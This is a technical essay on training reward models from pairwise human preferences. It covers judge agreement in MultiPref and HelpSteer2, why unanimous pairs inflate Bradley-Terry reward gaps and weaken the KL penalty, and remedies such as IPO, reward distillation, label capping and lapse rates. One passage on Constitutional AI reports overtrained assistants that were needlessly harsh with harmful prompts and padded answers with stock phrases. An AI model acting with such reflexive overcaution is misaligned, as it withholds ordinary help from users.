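In the test sets that Zhang and colleagues used, no judge voted against the majority's choice in 127 of 500 MultiPref pairs (25%) and 298 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (52%). These counts include pairs on which some judges declared a tie, so strict unanimity is rarer.

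Those rates don't require much consensus. If every pair in a dataset had a true split of 70 to 30, all four judges on a panel would agree on about 25% of pairs. With a split of 80 to 20, all three judges on a smaller panel would agree on 52%. Real pairs surely vary more, but these rates alone can't show that any pair has near-universal support.

Some of the agreement in published datasets comes from filtering. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three most similar ratings on each pair, dropped pairs where even those three were far apart, and then dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 and then to 0.878. The later HelpSteer3-Preference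 also keeps the three most similar ratings and reports a kappa of 0.890.

If five judges choose between only two options, at least three always agree, so keeping the three most similar votes would make every pair unanimous. The actual rule uses graded ratings, which weakens this effect, but three agreeing votes may still be what remains of a three-to-two split. The table's bound of 0.19 comes from this possibility.

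This kind of filtering, like taking the majority vote, also biases the labels, so their average no longer equals p. With p = 0.8, the majority of five judges favours the first answer 94% of the time. A reward model that fit this rate exactly would put the reward gap at 2.79 logits, about twice the correct 1.39.

### Whether reward models separate unanimous pairs from divided ones

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give smaller reward gaps to pairs that people disagree on. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, once with the majority's label for each pair and once with every vote as a separate example. They then grouped test pairs by level of agreement and measured the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher.

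| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote against the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Judges on opposite sides | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| Majority declared a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |

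The models gave tied pairs smaller reward gaps, so the gaps carry some information about how closely matched two responses are. But the gaps barely distinguished pairs on which annotators agreed from pairs on which they were divided. On MultiPref, pairs with significant preferences on both sides got the largest gaps. When Zhang and colleagues used a small gap to detect divided pairs, the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

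This is unsurprising with majority labels, since a 3–1 pair and a 4–0 pair are both labeled 1 in training. Training on all votes preserves the difference, but it lowered the models' confidence everywhere and hardly improved the separation. The test itself may be part of the reason. With five votes or fewer, many pairs in the "agreement" group must be there by chance, so the two groups differ less in their true shares than their labels suggest.

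Zhang and colleagues attribute more than three quarters of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, rather than to mistakes. For a MultiPref prompt about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, judges split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. A model would have to learn from the text alone that people disagree about this kind of difference.

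Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, provide related evidence, though not a replication. They trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, and found that using vote shares as soft labels gave smaller reward gaps than using majority labels. The effect on calibration was sometimes large. The two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref were about equally accurate on a separate preference benchmark (60.4% and 59.9%), but the cross-entropy was 0.663 with vote shares and 0.911 with majority labels. The majority-label model was so overconfident that it scored worse than assigning a probability of one half to every pair, which would give 0.693. With a 1-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, the choice of labels made almost no difference. Fang and colleagues did not report gaps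 separately for unanimous and divided pairs, so their results don't show how well vote shares separate the two.

### Agreement is not strength of preference

Even a perfectly measured p measures only the share of people who prefer an answer, not how much better they think it is. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that comparison data determine a choice probability for each pair that judges compare. Interpreting the scores as amounts of quality depends on the assumption about noise.

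If two copies of a good answer differ only in one misspelt word, almost everyone who notices the error will prefer the clean copy, even though almost nobody thinks it matters much. Thurstone's general model can describe this case with a correlation ρ close to 1, because judges' impressions of two nearly identical texts rise and fall together. The spread of the difference between those impressions, σ_AB, is then tiny. If each impression has a standard deviation of 1 and ρ is 0.999, σ_AB is 0.045, and a quality difference of just 0.1 produces a 99% majority. A difference ten times as large between two unrelated answers, with ρ = 0, produces only a 76% majority.

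Case V and the Bradley-Terry model assume the same spread for every pair, so under either model the 99% majority implies a large difference in quality. Case V would overstate the misspelling's importance by a factor of about 32. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues included a correlation between the two responses in one of their alternative reward models. But comparisons alone can't separate the size of a difference from the size of the noise, so Fang and colleagues needed extra labels on individual responses to set the scale.

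In ordinary data, agreement and strength of preference tend to go together. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less stable when the original preference was slight, as a model with constant noise predicts. But there are many exceptions. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of cases where both had received the same helpfulness score.

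Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the label a clear numerical meaning, but an annotator who followed the instruction would have to give the corrected spelling the strongest label. Some developers use ratings of how much better a response is as margins in the loss, but those ratings measure something other than the share of people who would prefer it.

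More votes would not solve the problem of the misspelt word. If a thousand judges all preferred the clean copy, the lower bound on p would be 0.997 and the reward gap would have to be at least 5.8 logits, even though the only improvement is one corrected word. Smoothing that weakens as votes accumulate would not solve it either, because such smoothing guards against mistaking chance agreement for consensus, and here the consensus is real.

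## How unanimous pairs stretch rewards and weaken the KL penalty

Because training stops, a reward model gives a unanimous pair a large but finite reward gap. Its size depends on how long training runs, the step size and the features that the network computes for the two responses. None of these measures how much better people think one response is. The gaps also affect the model's predictions for pairs that nobody judged and the language model that developers train on the rewards.

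### How fast the gap grows

When the target is 1, each training step pushes the reward gap Δ up in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ), the share of judges the model still predicts will dissent. This push weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so the gap keeps growing.

Suppose that training can adjust one gap without affecting any other, that the gap starts at zero, and that η is the step size. Treating the number of steps, t, as continuous gives

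dΔ/dt = η / (1 + e^Δ), and so Δ + e^Δ = 1 + ηt.

Once the gap is large, e^Δ is much larger than Δ, so the gap is close to log(ηt). The gap is 2.18 when ηt is 10, 4.57 at 100, 6.90 at 1,000 and 9.21 at 10,000. Ten times as much training adds about 2.3 logits to the gap. With a target of 0.95, the gap would level off at 2.94.

Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for linear classifiers with any number of weights in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If some set of weights classifies every example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow like the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction converges to that of the separator with the widest margin, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest example.

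With fixed features, the last layer of a reward model is a classifier of this kind. The gaps on the pairs closest to the boundary grow like log t, while a pair three times as far away has a gap that grows like 3 log t. Two pairs with the same unanimous label can end up with very different gaps because the features separate one more easily than the other.

If contradictory labels and shared parameters don't keep the reward gap finite, only a penalty on large rewards or the end of training limits it. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) describe early stopping as common in fine-tuning and treat it as a limit on how far the parameters can move from their starting values.

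Early stopping does little to limit a reward gap that training can adjust freely, because the gap grows logarithmically with the number of steps. Halving the steps lowers it by only 0.69 logits. To end at 2.94 instead of 6.90, training would have to stop after about a fiftieth of the steps, when the model might have learned little from its harder pairs.

### Why some gaps grow faster than others

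Some pairs are harder because their two responses look almost the same to the network. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, studied how this affects training. If h is the vector of features that the last layer receives, the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights has length

(1 − σ(Δ)) · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖.

The first factor measures how wrong the model is about the pair, and the second is the distance between the two responses' representations. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound proportional to the same distance, assuming that the features vary smoothly with the parameters. They also measured gradients for pairs with nearly equal reward gaps and found that they were larger when the representations were further apart.

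One example pairs a refusal with an answer to a harmful request, which are far apart. Another pairs correct code with a nearly identical version that contains a logical error. Judges might be unanimous about both pairs, but the first gets much larger updates. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models, the reasoning pairs were closest together and had the smallest gradients.

The distance affects the gap twice, because each training step changes the last layer's weights in proportion to the distance, and a given weight change alters the gap in proportion to the distance. With fixed features, the gap is therefore close to log(η · distance² · t). If one pair's responses are twice as far apart as another's, its gap is larger by log 4, or about 1.39 logits, after the same amount of training.

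Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the pair's distance relative to a running average. They tested it with two base models and two datasets. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points in all four combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points.

These results show that the reward models ranked responses better, but not that the gaps were closer to the right size. By the calculation above, NormBT halves the effect of distance on a unanimous pair's gap, from 1.39 logits to 0.69 when one distance is twice the other. The loss still has no finite minimum, because the target is still 1.

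### How extreme pairs disturb other comparisons

A large gap on one pair also changes the model's predictions for other pairs. Suppose that 99% of judges prefer answer A to a poor answer K, and 99% prefer answer B to K. The Bradley-Terry model adds the gaps, 4.60 for A over K and −4.60 for K over B, and predicts that judges will split evenly between A and B. If nine more judges in a thousand prefer A to K, raising the share to 99.9%, the first gap becomes 6.91 and the model predicts that 91% of judges will prefer A to B, even though none of those nine compared A with B.

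Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse this effect in general. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that i beats j follows from how each of them fares against k:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + (1 − P(i over k)) · (1 − P(k over j)) / (P(i over k) · P(k over j))).

The slope of this function is how much P(i over j) changes for a small change in P(i over k). When P(i over k) is 0.75 and P(k over j) is 0.25, the slope is 1.3. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is 25, so changing P(i over k) by a tenth of a percentage point changes P(i over j) by about 2.5 points. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the slope has no upper limit. Their proof covers any smooth, symmetric link function that rises from 0 to 1, so Thurstone's model has the same problem.

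Their formula for the size of the sensitive region puts the slope above 2 in about 7% of cases and above 10 in about 0.3%, assuming the two proportions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But hard labels push fitted probabilities towards 0 and 1, so extreme combinations should be more common.

The region also matters in practice because it includes every case where two good answers have both beaten a bad one. If every judge prefers A to K and B to K, the votes are not enough to tell which of A and B is better. Both gaps keep growing, and the difference between them depends on the details of training. If training can adjust the two gaps independently, and A's representation is twice as far from K's as B's is, A's lead over K will exceed B's by 1.39 logits. The model will then predict that 80% of judges prefer A to B, purely because of where the three texts lie in its feature space.

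Xu and Kankanhalli give an example of two models trained on the same data, in which i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time. One model learns 99.99% for the first pair and the other learns 98.01%. The second model predicts an even split between i and j, while the first predicts that 99.5% of judges will prefer i. (The paper prints 96%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

They also tested the effect by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of examples, and no example compared the first with the third. The second animal's share of wins over the third varied across datasets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They asked each trained model 200 times which animal it preferred. Fairly small changes in the data moved the learned preferences from near 0 to near 1.

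Some of the large swings occurred where the formula does not predict them. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that existing biases in the language model or optimisation difficulties may be responsible. The experiment shows that training on extreme preferences can be unstable, but it only partly supports the formula as the explanation.

They conclude that developers have to choose between modelling dominant preferences faithfully and keeping the other predictions stable. They think developers might accept the instability in a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, whereas a general-purpose model might do better with weakened preferences.

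They also suggest asking judges to rank three or more responses. This helps because the ranking includes a direct comparison of A and B. They instead argue that the probability of a whole ranking is less sensitive in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. But the two models make the same prediction for any two responses with given scores, so switching models doesn't make the prediction for A and B more stable.

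### Reward scale and the KL penalty

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective depends on the reward only through exp(r(x, y)/β), so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

A uniform stretch is therefore fairly harmless. If longer training doubled every reward gap, a developer could restore the original result exactly by doubling β. A developer who chooses β by trying several values would make this correction without noticing.

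However, unanimous pairs stretch the rewards unevenly. If a reward model trains ten times longer, the gap on a fifteen-to-five pair stays at 1.10, because its loss has a minimum there, while a freely adjustable gap on a unanimous pair grows by 2.3. With β = 0.1, the optimal odds for the fifteen-to-five pair don't change, but the odds favouring the unanimous winner increase ten-billion-fold, so no single value of β can correct both pairs.

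Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, substitute the infinite reward gap of a truly unanimous preference into the exact solution. The losing response then gets a probability of zero, however large β is. They conclude that the KL penalty becomes weaker as preferences become more deterministic.

An infinite reward gap outweighs the KL penalty at any finite β, because the penalty for abandoning a response is limited. Putting all the probability on one response y incurs a penalty of β · log(1/π_ref(y)). If the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69β, or 6.9 when β = 10.

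Small samples make the problem worse. Azar and colleagues describe a response that 80% of people prefer but that wins every vote in a small sample. With three judges, this would happen about half the time, as calculated earlier. The best model for that sample would give the losing response no probability, even though the best model for the true preferences would give it some.

### IPO, a bounded alternative

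Azar and colleagues show that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, both RLHF and DPO maximise the average logit of the probability that a response beats a rival, minus the KL penalty. With the logit, a small increase in a probability near 1 counts as much as a much larger increase near one half. To keep near-unanimous preferences from weakening the KL penalty, they replace the logit with the probability itself, which can't exceed 1, and call the resulting method IPO.

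The paper's example has two responses, each with probability 1/2 under the reference model, and everyone prefers the first. A rival drawn at random from the reference model is equally likely to be the second response or a copy of the first, which counts as a tie. The first response's average probability of winning is therefore 3/4, and the second's is 1/4. With these probabilities as rewards, the gap is 1/2, which moves the log-odds between the two responses by 1/(2β) from their value under the reference model.

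Like DPO, IPO trains the language model on the pairs directly. Its loss is

(h − 1/(2β))²,

where h is the shift in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. This loss is lowest at a finite shift, even for a unanimous pair. If a share p of judges prefers the first response, the best shift is (p − 1/2)/β. The table gives the resulting probability of the first response, starting from one half.

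| Choice proportion | RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | RLHF or DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

β values aren't comparable between the two methods, because IPO's rewards are probabilities and those of RLHF and DPO are logits, so the informative comparison is within each column. With β = 10, the RLHF and DPO solution stays close to the reference model for most proportions but puts all its probability on one response when the proportion reaches 1. The IPO solution hardly changes between 0.99 and 1.

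The drawback of this stability is that IPO treats a 90% majority and a real consensus almost alike. If the two answers to 17 × 24 are 408 and 398, IPO can raise the log-odds of 408 over 398 by at most 1/(2β). With β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 148. Whether that is enough depends on how often the reference model gets the answer wrong.

Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO in small simulations with no prompts and only three possible responses. In one dataset, a beat b, b beat c and a beat c, once each. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO put essentially all the probability on a for every value of β they tried, whereas IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large.

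They also report that DPO gives a response that never wins a probability of zero, while IPO lowers its probability only gradually. The dataset they print for this experiment may contain a misprint, because it compares only the other two responses, and neither loss would change the third response's share relative to its starting point on such data. The claim about DPO still follows from the DPO loss if the response has lost at least one comparison.

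In a final simulation with four responses, one response beat every other 75% of the time. Another beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to the other two. Azar and colleagues report that, with β = 0.1, IPO favoured the consistent winner, while DPO favoured the response with the 99% win. DPO's result is hard to explain from its loss, because with equal numbers of comparisons the optimum ranks responses by their total share of wins, which would also put the consistent winner first.

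### Why DPO is more exposed than a separate reward model

In practice, unanimous pairs harm DPO more than RLHF, even though the two methods have the same solution in theory. Azar and colleagues observe that RLHF's reward models underfit these pairs. An exact fit would require an infinite gap between the two responses' rewards, but regularisation keeps the fitted gap finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

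But underfitting helps only if the reward gap is small compared with β, and nothing in the standard loss ensures that. With β = 0.1, even a gap of 6.90 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 10³⁰. Azar and colleagues don't measure the gaps of real reward models, so their explanation is plausible, but their paper doesn't test it.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse the problem in DPO in more detail. They consider a dataset in which each response appears in only one pair and has its own free parameter. The shift in log-odds then tends to infinity for every pair, whatever the value of β, although β can affect how quickly training approaches this solution.

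DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so an infinite shift is possible even when both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's falls much faster. Fisch and colleagues prove that the models that minimize this loss include some that put nearly all their probability on texts that appear nowhere in the training data.

They illustrate this with a simple language model that counts words and ignores their order. Unless the two responses differ in very few words, DPO lowers an upper bound on the preferred response's probability at every step. The lost probability goes to texts that repeat the words that most distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. The decline is faster when the responses are similar, so early stopping has to balance damage on similar pairs against underfitting on the rest.

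Their remedy is to train a reward model first and then distil it into the language model. For each pair, the language model learns to match the reward model's gap by minimising

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · h)²,

where h is again the shift in the log-odds, here of y₁ over y₂. Any actual reward model gives a finite gap, so the target is finite too. Fisch and colleagues prove that, with data covering all prompts and responses, this leads to the same solution as reinforcement learning with that reward. The method still inherits any inflated gaps, but it moves them into a reward model, where developers can regularise or inspect them.

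A more cautious version lets the language model match any of several reward models and adds a penalty for assigning low probability to texts that the reference model would write. This is meant to make the language model do well even under the least favourable plausible reward.

The main experiment used an oracle reward model to relabel pairs of summaries from TL;DR, so that the same oracle could grade the results. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO. When it won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

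The advantage was much smaller on a dataset without this artificial bias. On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, an AI judge preferred the model distilled from several rewards in 49.7% of cases and the DPO model in 46.9%. When the model was distilled from a single reward, it and the DPO model each won 48.2%. These experiments mainly test protection against biased data and don't isolate unanimous pairs, so they are only indirect evidence that distillation solves the problem of infinite gaps.

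Fisch and colleagues also criticise IPO. Suppose a beats b and b beats c. IPO's target shift is 1/(2β) for each pair, which puts a ahead of c by 1/β. If a judge also prefers a to c, the target for that pair is 1/(2β) too. The best compromise then puts a ahead of c by only 2/(3β), so a vote for a over c brings them closer together, because the squared loss penalises a shift for being too large as well as too small.

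### Squared loss compared with logistic loss

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that DPO and IPO belong to the same family.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* takes a standard classification loss and replaces the reward difference with β times the shift in log-odds. The logistic loss gives DPO and the squared loss gives IPO. An exponential loss also fits, but like the logistic loss it keeps falling as the shift grows, so on a unanimous pair neither reaches a minimum at any finite shift.

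Agarwal and colleagues compared the logistic and squared losses on TL;DR, using a T5 language model with 770 million parameters. They had Gemini 1.0 Ultra judge each trained model's summaries against those of the initial model. With both losses, quality improved rapidly and peaked at about 2,000 steps. It then collapsed with the logistic loss but stayed fairly stable with the squared loss.

By the end of training, the average shift in log-odds was about 73 with the logistic loss and 4.7 with the squared loss when both methods used the initial model as the reference. A shift of 73 multiplies the odds by roughly 10³². Because the logistic runs used β = 0.1, this shift corresponds to a reward gap of 7.3 logits, or a predicted preference of 99.9%. The probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected summaries fell with both losses, but much more steeply with the logistic loss.

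Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature, which measures how sharply a loss bends around its minimum. The logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 at a reward gap of zero and only 0.00066 at 7.3, so the loss barely changes from one large gap to another. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. They prove a bound on the distance between the trained model and the best available one, and the bound loosens as the curvature falls.

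The two average shifts are not directly comparable because the squared-loss results used β = 0.5. In this version of the squared loss, the target shift is 1/β, so β = 0.1 would have raised the target from 2 to 10, still far below 73. Agarwal and colleagues also found little difference in quality between the values of β they tried with the squared loss.

The experiment covers one task, one fairly small model and one AI judge. Stopping the logistic run at 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse, but finding that point requires regular evaluation. The squared loss also assumes a less realistic model of choice, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. It makes the choice probability a linear function of the reward gap, so a large enough gap would push the probability above 1. Both methods train the language model directly on pairs, so the results don't show how much unanimous pairs harm a separate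 reward model.

### Whether normalising the rewards solves the problem

Developers who do train a separate reward model can rescale its output before reinforcement learning, as Christiano and colleagues did by giving the rewards a fixed standard deviation. This removes the excess completely if every gap has grown by the same factor. It can't correct gaps that have grown more than others, because dividing all the rewards by one number leaves the ratios between gaps unchanged.

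Suppose a reward model scores ten pairs, with each pair's two rewards centred on zero. In nine pairs, the labels split fifteen to five and the rewards differ by 1.10. In the tenth, the labels are unanimous. The table shows the effect of dividing all twenty rewards by their standard deviation.

| Fitted gap on the unanimous pair | Unanimous gap after normalising | Other gaps after normalising | Ratio |
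|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 4.21 | 1.57 | 2.7 |
| 6.90 | 5.71 | 0.91 | 6.3 |
| 9.21 | 5.95 | 0.71 | 8.4 |

Normalising does limit the unanimous gap, which can never exceed 6.32 in this example. But as the unanimous pair accounts for more of the overall spread, the other nine gaps shrink towards zero, even though the votes on those pairs haven't changed. The language model then learns less from the pairs on which people were divided. Lowering β would restore their influence, but it would also increase the unanimous pair's influence by the same factor.

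Normalising rewards separately for each prompt creates a different problem. With two responses per prompt, every gap becomes 2, whether 51% of judges preferred the winner or all of them did. With more responses, one very bad response can account for most of the spread, leaving the good ones with similar rewards.

Rescaling also means that a pair's reward gap no longer corresponds to its vote split. After normalising, a fifteen-to-five pair might have a gap of 1.57 or 0.71 instead of 1.10, depending on the other pairs in the batch. DPO has no equivalent step, because it has no separate rewards to rescale before training the language model.

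## Capping extreme labels

A developer can give a unanimous pair a finite best gap by changing its label. Capping sets a limit c between one half and 1. Any target above c becomes c, any target below 1 − c becomes 1 − c, and the rest stay as they are. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is still σ(Δ) minus the target, so the loss on a capped pair is lowest where σ(Δ) = c, which is a gap of

Δ = log(c / (1 − c)).

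The corresponding gap under Thurstone's normal curve is Φ⁻¹(c). The table gives both gaps and the factor by which the capped gap multiplies the odds between the two responses at the KL-penalised optimum.

| Cap | Largest gap (logits) | Largest gap (probits) | Odds factor, β = 1 | Odds factor, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.84 | 4 | 1.0 million |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.64 | 19 | 6.1 trillion |
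| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.33 | 99 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

Capping labels at 0.95 keeps the reward gap finite, but when β is 0.1, a single capped pair can still multiply the odds of the preferred response over the other by about six trillion. A developer would need a much lower cap or a larger β to keep the language model close to the reference model.

When σ(Δ) exceeds the cap c, training pushes the gap Δ back down with a strength of σ(Δ) − c, which can't exceed 1 − c. With a cap of 0.95, the push is at most 0.05, a tenth of the push that a hard label gives to a gap of zero, so training on other pairs can easily keep σ(Δ) above the cap. With a cap of 0.6, the push can reach 0.4.

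The cap limits the gap that a single label favours, but gaps in the fitted model can still be larger. If every judge prefers A to B and B to C, and c is 0.95, the fit puts A 2.94 logits above B and B 2.94 above C. A is then 5.89 above C, and the model predicts that 99.7% of judges will prefer A to C. If an equal number of judges now compare A with C and all choose A, the target for that pair is also 0.95. The best fit to all three labels reduces the two smaller gaps to 2.31 and the A–C gap to 4.62. Adding unanimous support for A over C therefore reduces the gap between them, which is the same fault that Fisch and colleagues found in IPO.

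Capping also erases differences among the strongest preferences. With twenty judges and a cap of 0.8, every count from sixteen to twenty gets the same target. If the judges unanimously prefer 408 to 398 as the answer to 17 × 24 but split sixteen to four over the tone of a letter, both comparisons get a target of 0.8.

Capping the share of votes can give a different result from capping each vote separately. A fifteen-to-five split is a share of 0.75, which is below a cap of 0.95, so capping the share leaves the reward gap at 1.10. If the twenty votes enter as separate rows with hard labels, each 1 becomes 0.95 and each 0 becomes 0.05. The average target falls to 0.725 and the gap to 0.97. When every pair has only one judgement, every label except a tie hits the cap. Capping is then identical to uniform label smoothing, which pulls all targets towards one half by the same proportion.

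### Clamped labels in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a much lower cap in *Constitutional AI*, where they replaced human judgements of harmlessness with AI judgements. They showed a language model, the feedback model, each pair of responses and one of sixteen written principles, and had it choose between answers "(A)" and "(B)". They rescaled the probabilities it assigned to the two answers to add up to 1 and used them as the target. They trained the reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness.

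When the feedback model answered without reasoning first, these soft labels gave much better results than hard labels of 0 and 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

When the feedback model reasoned in writing before giving its preference, its probabilities were nearly 0 or 1, because the reasoning had usually already named a winner. Clamping the probabilities to 20% to 80% improved results slightly, and clamping them to 40% to 60% improved results further. Bai and colleagues used the narrower range for their main experiments. Without clamping, the trained assistants learned to give more extreme responses.

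This is weak evidence for any particular cap. Bai and colleagues list clamping among strategies that "qualitatively" seemed to produce more diverse and better responses, but they give no table of results for the comparison. Before the list, they describe overtrained assistants that were too harsh with harmful prompts, or that put stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into their answers to most prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. This is probably what they meant by extreme.

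Calibration doesn't obviously explain why 0.6 worked better than 0.8. A label of 0.8 is calibrated if the feedback model's verdicts match a person's choice 80% of the time. A label of 0.6 is calibrated if they match only 60% of the time, which is little better than chance. Bai and colleagues found that models could pick the better response well over 90% of the time on an older set of 221 test comparisons. The training pairs were probably harder, since both responses came from the same model, but 60% still seems low.

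Clamping may have its effect partly by shrinking the reward scale. Suppose the feedback model would favour A in eight runs out of ten. Over many similar pairs, labels clamped at 40% and 60% average 56%, which gives a reward gap of 0.24 logits instead of 1.39. Bai and colleagues kept the same reinforcement learning settings in all their runs, so unless another step rescaled the rewards, smaller gaps made the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward.

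The clamp also applied only to the AI's harmlessness labels, not to the human judgements of helpfulness, so it shifted the reward model away from harmlessness and towards helpfulness. That shift alone might make an assistant less preachy. Training on unclamped labels with a larger β, or with fewer harmlessness pairs, would show how much of the improvement came from the clamp.

The assistant still learned a good deal from labels with a maximum gap of 0.41 logits. In crowdworkers' comparisons, the assistant trained on clamped labels was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on soft labels without written reasoning. The two versions also used different feedback models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

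### Averaging several verdicts

A developer can also run the judge several times and use the share of runs that favour each response. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes this estimate as

p̂ = (l₁ + l₂ + … + l_M) / M,

where M is the number of runs and each l is 1 if that run prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. For the judge that favours A eight times in ten, p̂ averages 0.8, whereas a clamped label can only be 0.4 or 0.6.

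The obstacle is compute, since soft labels with written reasoning would require several samples of reasoning per label, as Bai and colleagues noted. They averaged five samples when they tested their judges, which gave a small further gain in accuracy. Doing the same for all 182,831 training comparisons would have meant generating more than 900,000 samples.

Averaging makes extreme labels rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Five runs of this judge would still all choose A 33% of the time, and p̂ would then be 1. A developer who averages a few runs therefore still needs a cap or some other treatment for unanimous labels, although a cap of 0.95 would now change only those labels.

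The same difficulty arises when the votes come from several models. *zELO* (2025) describes a way to train rerankers, models that sort search results by relevance. An ensemble of language models compares documents in pairs, Thurstone's model converts the preferences into a relevance score for each document, and the reranker learns to predict the scores. The comparisons are sparse, which makes infinite scores more likely.

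With a small ensemble, the cap would largely determine the scale. If three models each cast one vote, each pair splits either 2–1 or 3–0. A 2–1 split gives a gap of 0.43 probits. A 3–0 split gives a gap of 1.64 with a cap of 0.95 and 2.33 with a cap of 0.99. The unanimous gap is therefore either 3.8 or 5.4 times the divided one, and the votes provide no basis for choosing between these ratios.

### Capping the prediction instead of the target

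Christiano and colleagues dealt with extreme preferences in a way that looks similar but works quite differently. They assumed a 10% chance that a person responds at random, whatever the difference in reward. With this lapse rate, the predicted probability of choosing the first clip becomes

P = 0.05 + 0.9 · σ(Δ),

which runs from 0.05 to 0.95. Their reason was that people make errors at a constant rate, which doesn't fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme.

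Δ can still take any value even though P is limited. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the prediction P equals the observed proportion p, which means σ(Δ) = (p − 0.05)/0.9.

| Observed proportion | Gap without lapses (logits) | Gap with a 10% lapse rate (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 0.94 | 2.75 | 4.49 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | infinite |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

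Every finite gap above zero gets larger, because the model treats some of the dissenting votes as inattention. For a label of 0.94, it attributes five of the six percentage points of dissent to random answers. The proportion among attentive judges is then about 0.989, or odds of 89 to 1.

The lapse rate also makes some finite gaps infinite. Suppose judges prefer A to B by twenty votes to one. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of log 20, or 3.00. With a 10% lapse rate the gap is infinite, because the observed proportion of 0.952 is above 0.95, the highest probability the model can give A. The vote for B keeps the gap finite in the ordinary model because its probability falls to zero as the gap grows, but with lapses that probability never falls below 0.05.

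The lapse rate also does little to slow training on a unanimous pair. After the same number of steps, a freely adjustable gap reaches 6.90 logits with hard labels and no lapses, and 6.85 with lapses. Christiano and colleagues also used a penalty on large weights, which, unlike the lapse rate, does hold the rewards down. They adjusted its strength to keep the loss on held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

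The lapse rate limits the loss from a label that contradicts a large reward gap. For example, a judge might pick B when the reward gap is 6.90 in favour of A.

| Method | Best gap if all judges pick A | Loss from the vote for B | Push back towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | infinite | 6.90 | 0.999 |
| Target capped at 0.95 | 2.94 | 6.56 | 0.949 |
| 10% lapse rate | infinite | 2.98 | 0.018 |

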